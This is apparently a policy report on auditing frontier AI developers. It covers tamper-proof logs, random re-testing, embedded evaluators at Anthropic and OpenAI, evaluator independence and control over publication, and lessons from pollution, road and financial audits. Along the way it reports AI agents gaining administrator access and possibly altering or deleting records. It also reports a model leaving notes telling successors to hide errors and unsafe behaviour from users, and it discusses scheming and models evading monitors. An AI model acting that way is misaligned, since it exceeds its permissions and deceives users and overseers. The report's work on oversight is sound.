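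The log has to be on a separate system that the model under test can't control. By 19 July, agents at OpenAI had gained administrator access to the software that contained the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages in any way that mattered, but they could not rule it out. A daily copy on a separate machine would have let them compare versions. METR has since argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security.

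Records outside the developer's control can be useful even if nobody designed them for an audit. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until after Reuters published the story (Nolan, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site and used its edit history to rebuild deleted pages. They did not need access to OpenAI's records to do this.

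An append-only log preserves false entries as well as true ones, including any errors in a model's own account of what it did. The developer should therefore also record network traffic and computer activity from outside the model's environment, so that the auditor can look for contradictions. The log also doesn't cover systems that the developer never connected to it.

### Repeating some of the tests

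An auditor can also check records by rerunning some of the tests. The developer would first send hashes of all its results, and the auditor would then choose which tests to repeat. This order stops the developer from preparing a few tests carefully and neglecting the rest.

Suppose a developer has run 200 tests and misreported ten of them. An auditor who repeats 20 at random has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the developer misreported only one test, the chance is 10%. Repeating tests at random is therefore a good way to expose widespread carelessness, but it will probably miss a single false result. An auditor who suspects a particular test should repeat it as well as a random sample.

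A different result also does not prove that the original record was false, since Anthropic's internal model usually behaved differently when the company restarted it. The auditor would need to repeat the run several times from the same checkpoint with the same settings to tell chance from misreporting. Outside researchers could in principle run such experiments on the main model from the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI still has an encrypted copy, but OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers could not use it.

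## Do evaluators working inside AI companies get the access and independence they need?

The investigators who studied the Hugging Face incident could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to that of their own employees. Some evaluators now see far more than a customer could. But evaluators at OpenAI have less freedom than staff, and both companies still choose who evaluates them and have some control over what the public can read.

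### What an embedded assessment involves

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper led by the research group GovAI, argues that this is especially useful for risks that depend on how a company uses its own models. A copy of the developer's systems built for a remote evaluator might soon be out of date, because the real systems change constantly as staff fine-tune models and give them new tools and permissions.

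In the hypothetical intrusion test, a remote auditor could rerun the 50 tasks. An embedded evaluator could also attend the meeting where staff chose between 30% and 50%, and ask a follow-up question the same afternoon. If something later went wrong, the evaluator could start investigating sooner, because they would already have a contract, a login and some knowledge of the company's systems. During short placements at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, METR found previously unknown weaknesses in both companies' monitoring, which shows some of the value of this access.

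The GovAI paper sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before they begin.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three at a minimum, and more later |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work |
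| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | When the developer likes; at regular intervals; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree all of them in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing; the fact of the review; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
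| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; the government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government |

The second question matters most for judging the companies' promises, because "employee-like access" is vague when employees in different jobs see different things. The paper therefore specifies the access given to employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. Evaluators should also get anything else they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

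Continuous assessment would help keep audits up to date. At the pace of releases that Gomez and colleagues cite, a quarterly report would give readers roughly one update per major model. Continuous assessment would also let evaluators check whether a fix had worked. When METR and Redwood Research finished their three-week exercise at OpenAI in August, the company told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

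An audit prevents nothing if the developer ignores it, so the paper proposes making one senior employee formally responsible for responding. Serious or unresolved concerns would be escalated to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The developer would then publish the recommendations it accepted, a plan for carrying them out, and regular updates. A government body would become involved only if everything else had failed.

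### Testing four claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a narrower design, in which evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and then report the results publicly. The design concerns scheming, where an AI model covertly undermines its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues. They concern what Apollo calls subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control:

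1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim needs different evidence. An evaluator would check the first against the tasks and rewards the developer used in training, and the third against records of the company's own use of the model. Both are reasonable concerns. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recounts OpenAI's disclosure that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

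The claims also depend on one another. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the third claim is supported by the fact that a company's monitors have raised no alarms about internal use. If a model had attempted subversion four times and the monitors caught half of all attempts, the chance of seeing no alarms would be only 6%. If they caught one attempt in ten, the chance would be 66%, and the lack of alarms would be very weak evidence. The evaluator therefore has to test the fourth claim before relying on the third. Evaluation awareness weakens the second claim in a similar way.

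A claim-based design gives the evaluator a definite question and makes it harder for a developer to answer with generalities, but it could miss a danger that nobody has made a claim about. For example, an evaluator who tested four claims about scheming would have had no reason to look for the gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards. The GovAI paper recommends that later assessments range more widely, so that evaluators can find problems the developer hasn't thought of.

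Apollo itself doesn't think a list of claims can replace deep access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Apollo hoped to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the incident did involve an internal model that the public had never used.

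### The September pledges and what Anthropic did next

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators even if no competitor did the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

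Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and speak directly to employees. It also said that many details were still undecided. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

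In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The company said that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that it wanted evaluators to see this material and share their evidence and conclusions.

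In the tables below, "unclear" marks terms that public accounts leave open.

| Term at Anthropic | Accenture's Faculty | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Testing and attacking models, assessing alignment, testing safeguards | Risk assessments |
| Duration | Investment planned over five years; length of assessments unclear | Unclear |
| Systems | Access comparable to an employee's promised; details unsettled | Employee-like access |
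| Staff contact | Direct conversations promised | Exact rules unclear |
| Redaction | Unclear | Unclear |
| Publication | Unclear, but Anthropic may approve reports by new evaluators | METR publishes its results |

METR's arrangement comes closer to what Amodei promised. Its heavily redacted November report suggests the access was substantial, but the phrase "employee-like" doesn't make clear whether METR could search for records itself or had to ask for them.

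### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI took longer to announce its evaluators, but more of the terms of its agreements are public. On 16 November, it said it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will study.

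| Term at OpenAI | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly undermine their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; a further study of monitors planned | Gaps in OpenAI's own post-training alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and alignment |
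| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Systems | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Unclear | Models' internals |
| Staff contact | Employees approved by OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
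| Publication | Two reports | Findings after redaction | Findings after redaction | Findings as the work progresses |

These are considerable improvements on a few days of testing shortly before a release. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. It will now have a team of six for four months, or about 520 working days in total if all six work full time. The team will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and examine training runs, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. This is close to the training history Apollo had been asking for since July.

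METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. The Hugging Face investigators, by contrast, had to start from transcripts that OpenAI had picked. However, METR can't choose to look at a different training run in this first phase, so it couldn't investigate a problem that arose in another run.

Goodfire's work looks less like an audit. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer. The Frontier Model Forum calls this supplementation. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, though he welcomes the extra help.

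### What Apollo may do with employees' statements

Apollo may publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose, in the invented intrusion test, an engineer tells Apollo that a manager saw the score of 50% and asked someone to recalculate it. Apollo could look for a dated message or an earlier draft of the memo, and report the recalculation if it found either. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could not publish the account, but it could tell readers that it could not confirm how the company settled on its score.

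Such a rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. Apollo's right to report refusals also matters because it lets readers know that something is missing. Its value depends on how specific Apollo can be. Readers would learn much more from "OpenAI declined to confirm an account of how it chose which runs to count" than from "OpenAI declined one request". A company could also make its refusals less informative by turning down harmless requests as well as awkward ones.

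Asking for confirmation might also expose the employee. If only two people on the approved list knew about the recalculation, OpenAI could probably guess who had talked. Apollo could reduce this risk by finding a written record first, but it would need a way to search for one.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. OpenAI responded that its assessors can ask to speak to people not yet approved, and that there is a process for confirming what they hear informally.

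A short list of employees whom evaluators may interview can easily leave out the people who know about a problem. Suppose three of 200 relevant employees know about one, and Apollo may speak freely to 20 of the 200. A random list would have a 27% chance of including at least one of the three. The chance could be much higher if the list were made up of people who work on the subject, and would be lower if it were drawn up to avoid embarrassment. Apollo might have trouble telling which kind of list it had received.

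### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

An evaluator may have good access and still have reasons to go easy on the company. The most basic reason is that the developer picks its evaluators and can decline to invite them back. NPR described the relationship as lopsided. METR has reviewed models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, but nobody can do this for a model that exists only on a developer's servers. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The Hugging Face investigators acknowledged a similar pressure on their own report.

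According to Reuters, companies and evaluators have considered protecting trade secrets by barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This could further weaken evaluators' independence, because a small team that could work with only one developer would have much more to lose from an unwelcome report than an organisation that worked with four and could carry on after losing one.

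Payment raises the same difficulty more directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work itself because it considers the work urgent, although it says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. Experiments in other industries have found that changing who pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports. A shared fund would make an evaluator's income depend less on satisfying one company, as long as the companies paying into the fund did not also decide who received the money.

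An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on the company it is evaluating. METR planned to use its own funding for embedded work at Anthropic, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens. The tokens can matter a lot, as OpenAI's free credits did in the Hugging Face investigation.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it refuses money from the companies and their executives, but that doesn't rule out influence through personal relationships. Apollo Research says it excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. This rule helps with shareholdings, but it can't remove an interest the whole organisation shares,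 such as wanting another contract.

Funding alone may not create independent evaluators, because few organisations can do this work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes most of them as small non-profits that very valuable companies have suddenly asked for help. If a developer fell out with one of them, it might not find an equally qualified replacement. This gives evaluators a little bargaining power, but it could also leave the public without an assessment.

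### Other business with the developer

Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, that Anthropic would become one of Accenture's select strategic partners, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture therefore has a reason to want customers to trust Claude, apart from any fee for the evaluation. It could lose consulting work if its findings made businesses nervous about the model.

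The arrangement does not meet the conditions that evaluators published for themselves. On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter about what would make embedded evaluators independent, and by October more than 200 had signed. The letter's minimum conditions are that AI companies do not own or govern an evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them, and that its payment does not depend on what it finds. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also compared Accenture's partnership with the condition on other business.

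Anthropic's own test in October was that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A consultancy as large as Accenture might pass that test, because it could probably survive the loss of any one partner. But the people who run its Claude business could still lose a great deal, so the letter's stricter rule protects better. Faculty's separate role within Accenture may help, if the staff who sell Claude have no influence over the staff who evaluate it.

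Goodfire's independence is less clear. The Information, in a report Mowshowitz cites, said that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company has more reason than usual to keep a project's main customer happy when that customer might also buy the company.

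### Who controls the report

The companies were much less generous in negotiations over publication than in their September promises. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, the discussions between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

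Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told returning evaluators that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

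A right to approve a whole report is stronger than a right to remove confidential information, but how much stronger depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covered everything the company had not published, the evaluator would need permission to publish almost any new finding. The GovAI paper therefore recommends a narrow right to redact, under which the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The paper also mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Anthropic already had a similar power to veto several of METR's reviews.

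OpenAI's terms for evaluators have improved since the summer. After the monitoring exercise in July and August, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page internal report but published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two organisations could not reveal on their own whether it had. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. Under the November agreement, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and its readers' ability to check them.

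OpenAI may still remove evidence behind Apollo's conclusions if that evidence is confidential. Suppose Apollo concludes that training rewarded subversion and supports this with ten examples, all from secret training tasks. OpenAI could not remove the conclusion merely because it looked bad, but it might be able to remove all ten examples. Readers would learn that there was a problem but would have to take Apollo's word for its size. That is far better than learning nothing, although OpenAI could dispute the finding and no one outside could judge who was right.

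### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees also need to know that they can safely talk to evaluators. In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what the company said were violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was still finalising contracts with assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

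Korbak had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face incident, so he would have had many legitimate reasons to share sensitive information with outsiders. The public evidence does not show whether he or his colleagues went beyond what the company allowed. The two accounts could be partly compatible, if OpenAI regarded the communication that the employees describe as a breach of its rules.

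The effect on other staff may not depend on which account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were confused and afraid to speak, and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If that fear is widespread, embedded evaluators will learn less from interviews, however many people they are allowed to meet. The GovAI paper predicts that informal conversations will reveal concerns that employees have not raised with management, but frightened staff would avoid those conversations first.

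OpenAI needs to be able to discipline people who leak its secrets. This would conflict less with outside assessment if the company wrote down what employees may tell evaluators and promised not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. In their letter, the evaluators also ask for protection from retaliation.

### Is this employee-level access?

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An ordinary employee could ask a colleague an unplanned question or come across a worrying discussion. Korbak argued that embedded auditing will work only if evaluators have real employee-level access and the company has not simply hired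 them for a specific job. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

Mowshowitz takes a milder view. He is glad that OpenAI has invited credible evaluators without being forced to, and thinks the agreements may well satisfy the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment that leading AI companies signed in September. But he agrees that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

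Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, whereas the GovAI paper recommends continuous assessment and access equal to that of comparable employees. None of the four agreements clearly covers the permissions and security controls of OpenAI's internal agents, one of the three areas the paper describes as essential. The Apollo agreement comes much closer to the paper's recommendations on redaction, and its two reports in four months would roughly match the recommended pace. Apollo has described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader access.

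Restricted access can leave an evaluator unable to answer quite simple questions. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research. A model may do well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down, but an outsider needs the training data and logs to find out whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. Apollo should be able to answer such questions about subversion, but an evaluator who became suspicious about something else would first have to persuade OpenAI to widen the agreement.

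Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, responded that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking important safety claims. The agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI withhold information if sharing it would be technically unfeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. These grounds are reasonable but broad, since almost everything about how a company trains its best model is intellectual property.

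Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator inside the building may overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment and may pick up practical know-how that no redaction can remove afterwards. Companies can respond by supplying their own devices, escorting visitors, checking what leaves the premises and asking evaluators not to join a competitor for some time afterwards. OpenAI supplied devices and escorted visitors in the summer exercise. The GovAI paper points out that an evaluator bound by such a waiting period could be a smaller risk than an employee who can go straight to a competitor.

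Security concerns are a better reason for OpenAI to supervise evaluators closely than to choose which employees they meet. Those concerns may also justify some limits on Slack access, since a search could turn up secrets from any part of the company. But OpenAI could still let evaluators search the channels of the teams they are assessing, or run searches for them and report how many messages it withheld.

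Developers also face risks that evaluators can't remove. Information an evaluator holds could come out in a lawsuit, and a company that volunteers for scrutiny may look worse than a competitor that refuses it. The GovAI paper accepts that this could discourage companies from taking part, but argues that they will have to bear much of the risk because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would provide no assurance.

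Finally, OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and help establish good practice. Anthropic said much the same in September about access, reporting and funding. There is no agreed standard, but by November both companies had the evaluators' minimum conditions and the GovAI paper's detailed recommendations to work from. The lack of a standard may explain why the first agreements differ, but not why OpenAI's evaluators can't read Slack or why Anthropic began with a business partner.

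Apollo's reports will at least give readers a way to judge the restrictions, because they will list the questions that Apollo could not assess.

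## What do audits in other industries show about access and independence?

AI developers choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. Companies in many other industries have long hired and paid their own auditors, and in a few places researchers have measured how well those audits work.

The best evidence comes from two randomised experiments, one on factory pollution in India and one on road building in Indonesia. Studies of private companies' loans have found correlations between audits and interest rates but can't fully rule out other explanations. Enron, Volkswagen and New York City's law on hiring software are single cases, so they can show how an audit fails but not how often audits fail.

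| Case | Evidence | What outsiders could not see | What auditors or testers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution in Gujarat | Randomised experiment | Factories' true emissions | Emissions on the day of a visit |
| Village roads in Indonesia | Randomised experiment | What villages really spent | Accounts and the road itself |
| Loans to private companies | Correlation, with statistical corrections | The reliability of companies' accounts | Accounts and supporting records |
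| Enron | Single case | Debts and losses held in partnerships | Most records, though Enron withheld some |
| Volkswagen | Single case | Emissions on the road | Emissions in a laboratory |
| Hiring software in New York | Search for published audits | Which employers the law covered | Data from employers or software vendors |

The Indian experiment is mainly evidence about independence, and the Indonesian one is mainly evidence about the threat of being audited. Neither varied how much the auditors could see.

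### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for filing a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

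Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system, which ran for two years. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the more accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

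Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but repeat checks found that only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat checks. Auditors were apparently inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention.

Across all pollutants, about 44 of every 100 readings under the old system actually exceeded the limit, but auditors reported only about 16 of them. Under the new system, about 39 exceeded it and auditors reported about 33. If auditors seldom recorded a reading within the limit as a violation, the reform raised the detection rate (d in the earlier formula) from roughly 35% to 85%.

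Auditors had much the same access to factories under both systems. Some audit firms worked under both at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Access to a factory doesn't help the regulator if the auditor leaves the violations they see out of the report.

Factories under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than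 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where the excess was small.

Because each factory got the whole package, the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Auditors could take the higher fee without changing how they report if nobody rechecked their work. Even with repeat checks, a reputation for leniency would still win them clients unless they were assigned at random.

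An AI industry fund could fairly easily copy the central payment. Random assignment would be harder, because there are few qualified evaluators and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better in such settings. Rechecks would also have to cover a larger share of audits. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 factories a year. If a random fifth of those audits were rechecked, a team that always cheated would have about a 4% chance of escaping a recheck that year. An evaluator that did two AI audits a year would have a 64% chance.

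AI audits lack other conditions that were present in Gujarat. The state has a numerical limit for each pollutant, and two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings at the same chimney. A rerun of the invented intrusion test might give nearly as consistent a result, but no instrument measures whether a model has bad goals. The factories also had good reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had the electricity or water cut off at least once at about a tenth of them.

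### Road audits in Indonesia

A national programme in Indonesia gives villages grants, typically about $8,800, for small building projects. Many villages use the money to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages about to build such roads. Officials in a randomly chosen group of villages were told before construction began that the government's audit agency was certain to audit them. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. Auditors would read their findings aloud at a public village meeting.

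Olken needed a measure of the missing money that didn't depend on the villages' accounts or the government's auditors. He sent engineers to dig ten holes at random points in each road and measure the layers of material. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, and compared the estimate with what the village said it had spent. Some sand and gravel always disappears during construction, so his team also built four short test roads with known amounts of material and measured how much they could later recover.

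In Olken's study, about 28% of road spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19% in villages that expected one. Olken's overall estimate of the difference is about eight percentage points, but the result depends on the statistical method, and one version finds a drop of only about five points, which could be due to chance.

The threat of an audit seems to explain most of the drop in missing spending. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction, and others only after engineers had measured the road. Missing spending fell by similar amounts in both groups, even though the second group had no audit findings to respond to before the measurement. An AI developer might also behave better before its auditor arrives, as Anthropic may have done when it assembled transcripts for METR and found a fourth incident.

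Cheating was concentrated in the part of the accounts that was hardest to check. Villages reported prices very close to the real ones, presumably because anyone could ask what a load of gravel cost. All the missing money came from overstated quantities. Project officials in audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, and the auditors did not examine hiring. If an AI auditor checked only the scores of tests a developer had run, a developer under pressure might similarly spend less effort on faking scores and more on choosing easy tests.

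Almost a fifth of the money was missing even when an audit was certain. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, rather than proof of theft. However, villages that did better on the auditors' administrative checklist had less missing money, whereas the auditors' ratings of the road itself did not predict how much was missing. This supports giving AI auditors access to decision records as well as to the model, though a road and a language model are very different products.

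Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects. In some villages, he had hundreds of invitations to the public accounting meetings sent out, and in others he added anonymous comment forms. On average, neither made much difference to missing spending, but the comment forms seemed to help when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads connected to the village government handed them out, the comments were slightly more favourable and missing spending did not fall, probably because officials had given the forms to their supporters. OpenAI's power to approve which employees Apollo Research can interview gives the company a similar opportunity to choose people likely to give favourable accounts, even if it has a legitimate reason for that power.

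In *Monitoring Corruption*, a working paper that builds on Olken's experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that more participation by villagers greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no such effect in villages with one. They argue that people take less part in monitoring when they can rely on an effective audit. If the same is true in AI, outside researchers could scrutinize a developer less because it is audited, and a weak audit would then do harm by reducing that scrutiny as well as by missing problems.

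The deterrent effect could carry over to AI fairly well, because it requires only that the developer expects a competent audit and dislikes the consequences. In Indonesia, the consequences were mainly social and political. Criminal prosecution was rare, but auditors reported their findings to the project leaders' neighbours, and the audits had the largest effect where the village head would soon face re-election. Public embarrassment may also worry a company that sells a consumer product, although its customers cannot vote out its chief executive.

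Olken could tell that the audits had worked because he could compare the money spent with the materials in the ground. Researchers have no equivalent way to measure the actual danger of a model that an auditor has cleared. Counting serious incidents would help only with common harms, because a developer could run a one-in-a-hundred risk of catastrophe for years without one occurring.

### Company accounts and the cost of borrowing

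In the United States, companies with publicly traded shares must have their accounts audited, but most private companies can choose whether to, so researchers can compare the interest rates that lenders charge private companies with and without an audit. If audits are worth more where outsiders know less, they should be especially valuable to private companies, which publish little and have no share price to reflect investors' views.

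In *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, Minnis (2010) used a confidential database of private American companies, about three-quarters of which had no audit. Audited companies paid interest rates 0.64 percentage points lower on average, or $6,400 less a year on a $1 million loan. Cassar's *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* cites a difference of 0.69 points from another version of the study.

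Lenders also gave more weight to audited figures, such as a company's ability to cover its interest payments, when setting interest rates. They had good reason to, because audited profits better predicted the company's cash flow the following year. Most of the improvement in prediction came from accruals, which depend heavily on estimates and so are easier to get wrong or manipulate than records of cash.

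Both benefits were larger for smaller companies. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether audits are more valuable for more opaque companies, and the result is consistent with that. But Minnis used size to represent how good a company's own accountants were, not how much lenders knew. Small companies may have poor records, and lenders may also have trouble learning about them by other means, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Cassar points out that lenders to private companies have other sources of information, which may limit what an audit adds.

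It is also hard to know whether the audits caused the lower rates. Well-run companies might be both more likely to hire an auditor and safer to lend to. Minnis tried to correct for this by using differences in state regulations that affected the market for audits but should not have directly affected interest rates. He also compared audited companies with similar unaudited ones. These methods make the result more credible, though not as credible as random assignment would make it.

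Other studies, several of which Minnis cites, have found different results. Loan files from two banks showed an interest rate benefit of 0.25 percentage points, and a study in South Korea found 0.60, but a survey of small American companies found no link between audits and interest rates. *Cost of debt for private firms revisited* (Ichev, Koren and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of Minnis. Among 7,420 small private companies that were free to choose whether to be audited, those with an audit paid interest rates at least 1.7 percentage points higher in most estimates, whether or not they had hired one of the four largest audit firms.

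Ichev and colleagues argue that some risky companies choose an audit because lenders would otherwise refuse them. On this account, the higher rate reflects the companies' risk, and the audit may still be very valuable to them. The audited companies' earnings also predicted their future performance less well, again the opposite of what Minnis found.

Voluntary audits of AI developers will have the same problem. A developer might invite evaluators because it is unusually careful, or because it wants to regain trust after a serious incident. A simple comparison between audited and unaudited developers could therefore make audits look effective or harmful even if they had no effect.

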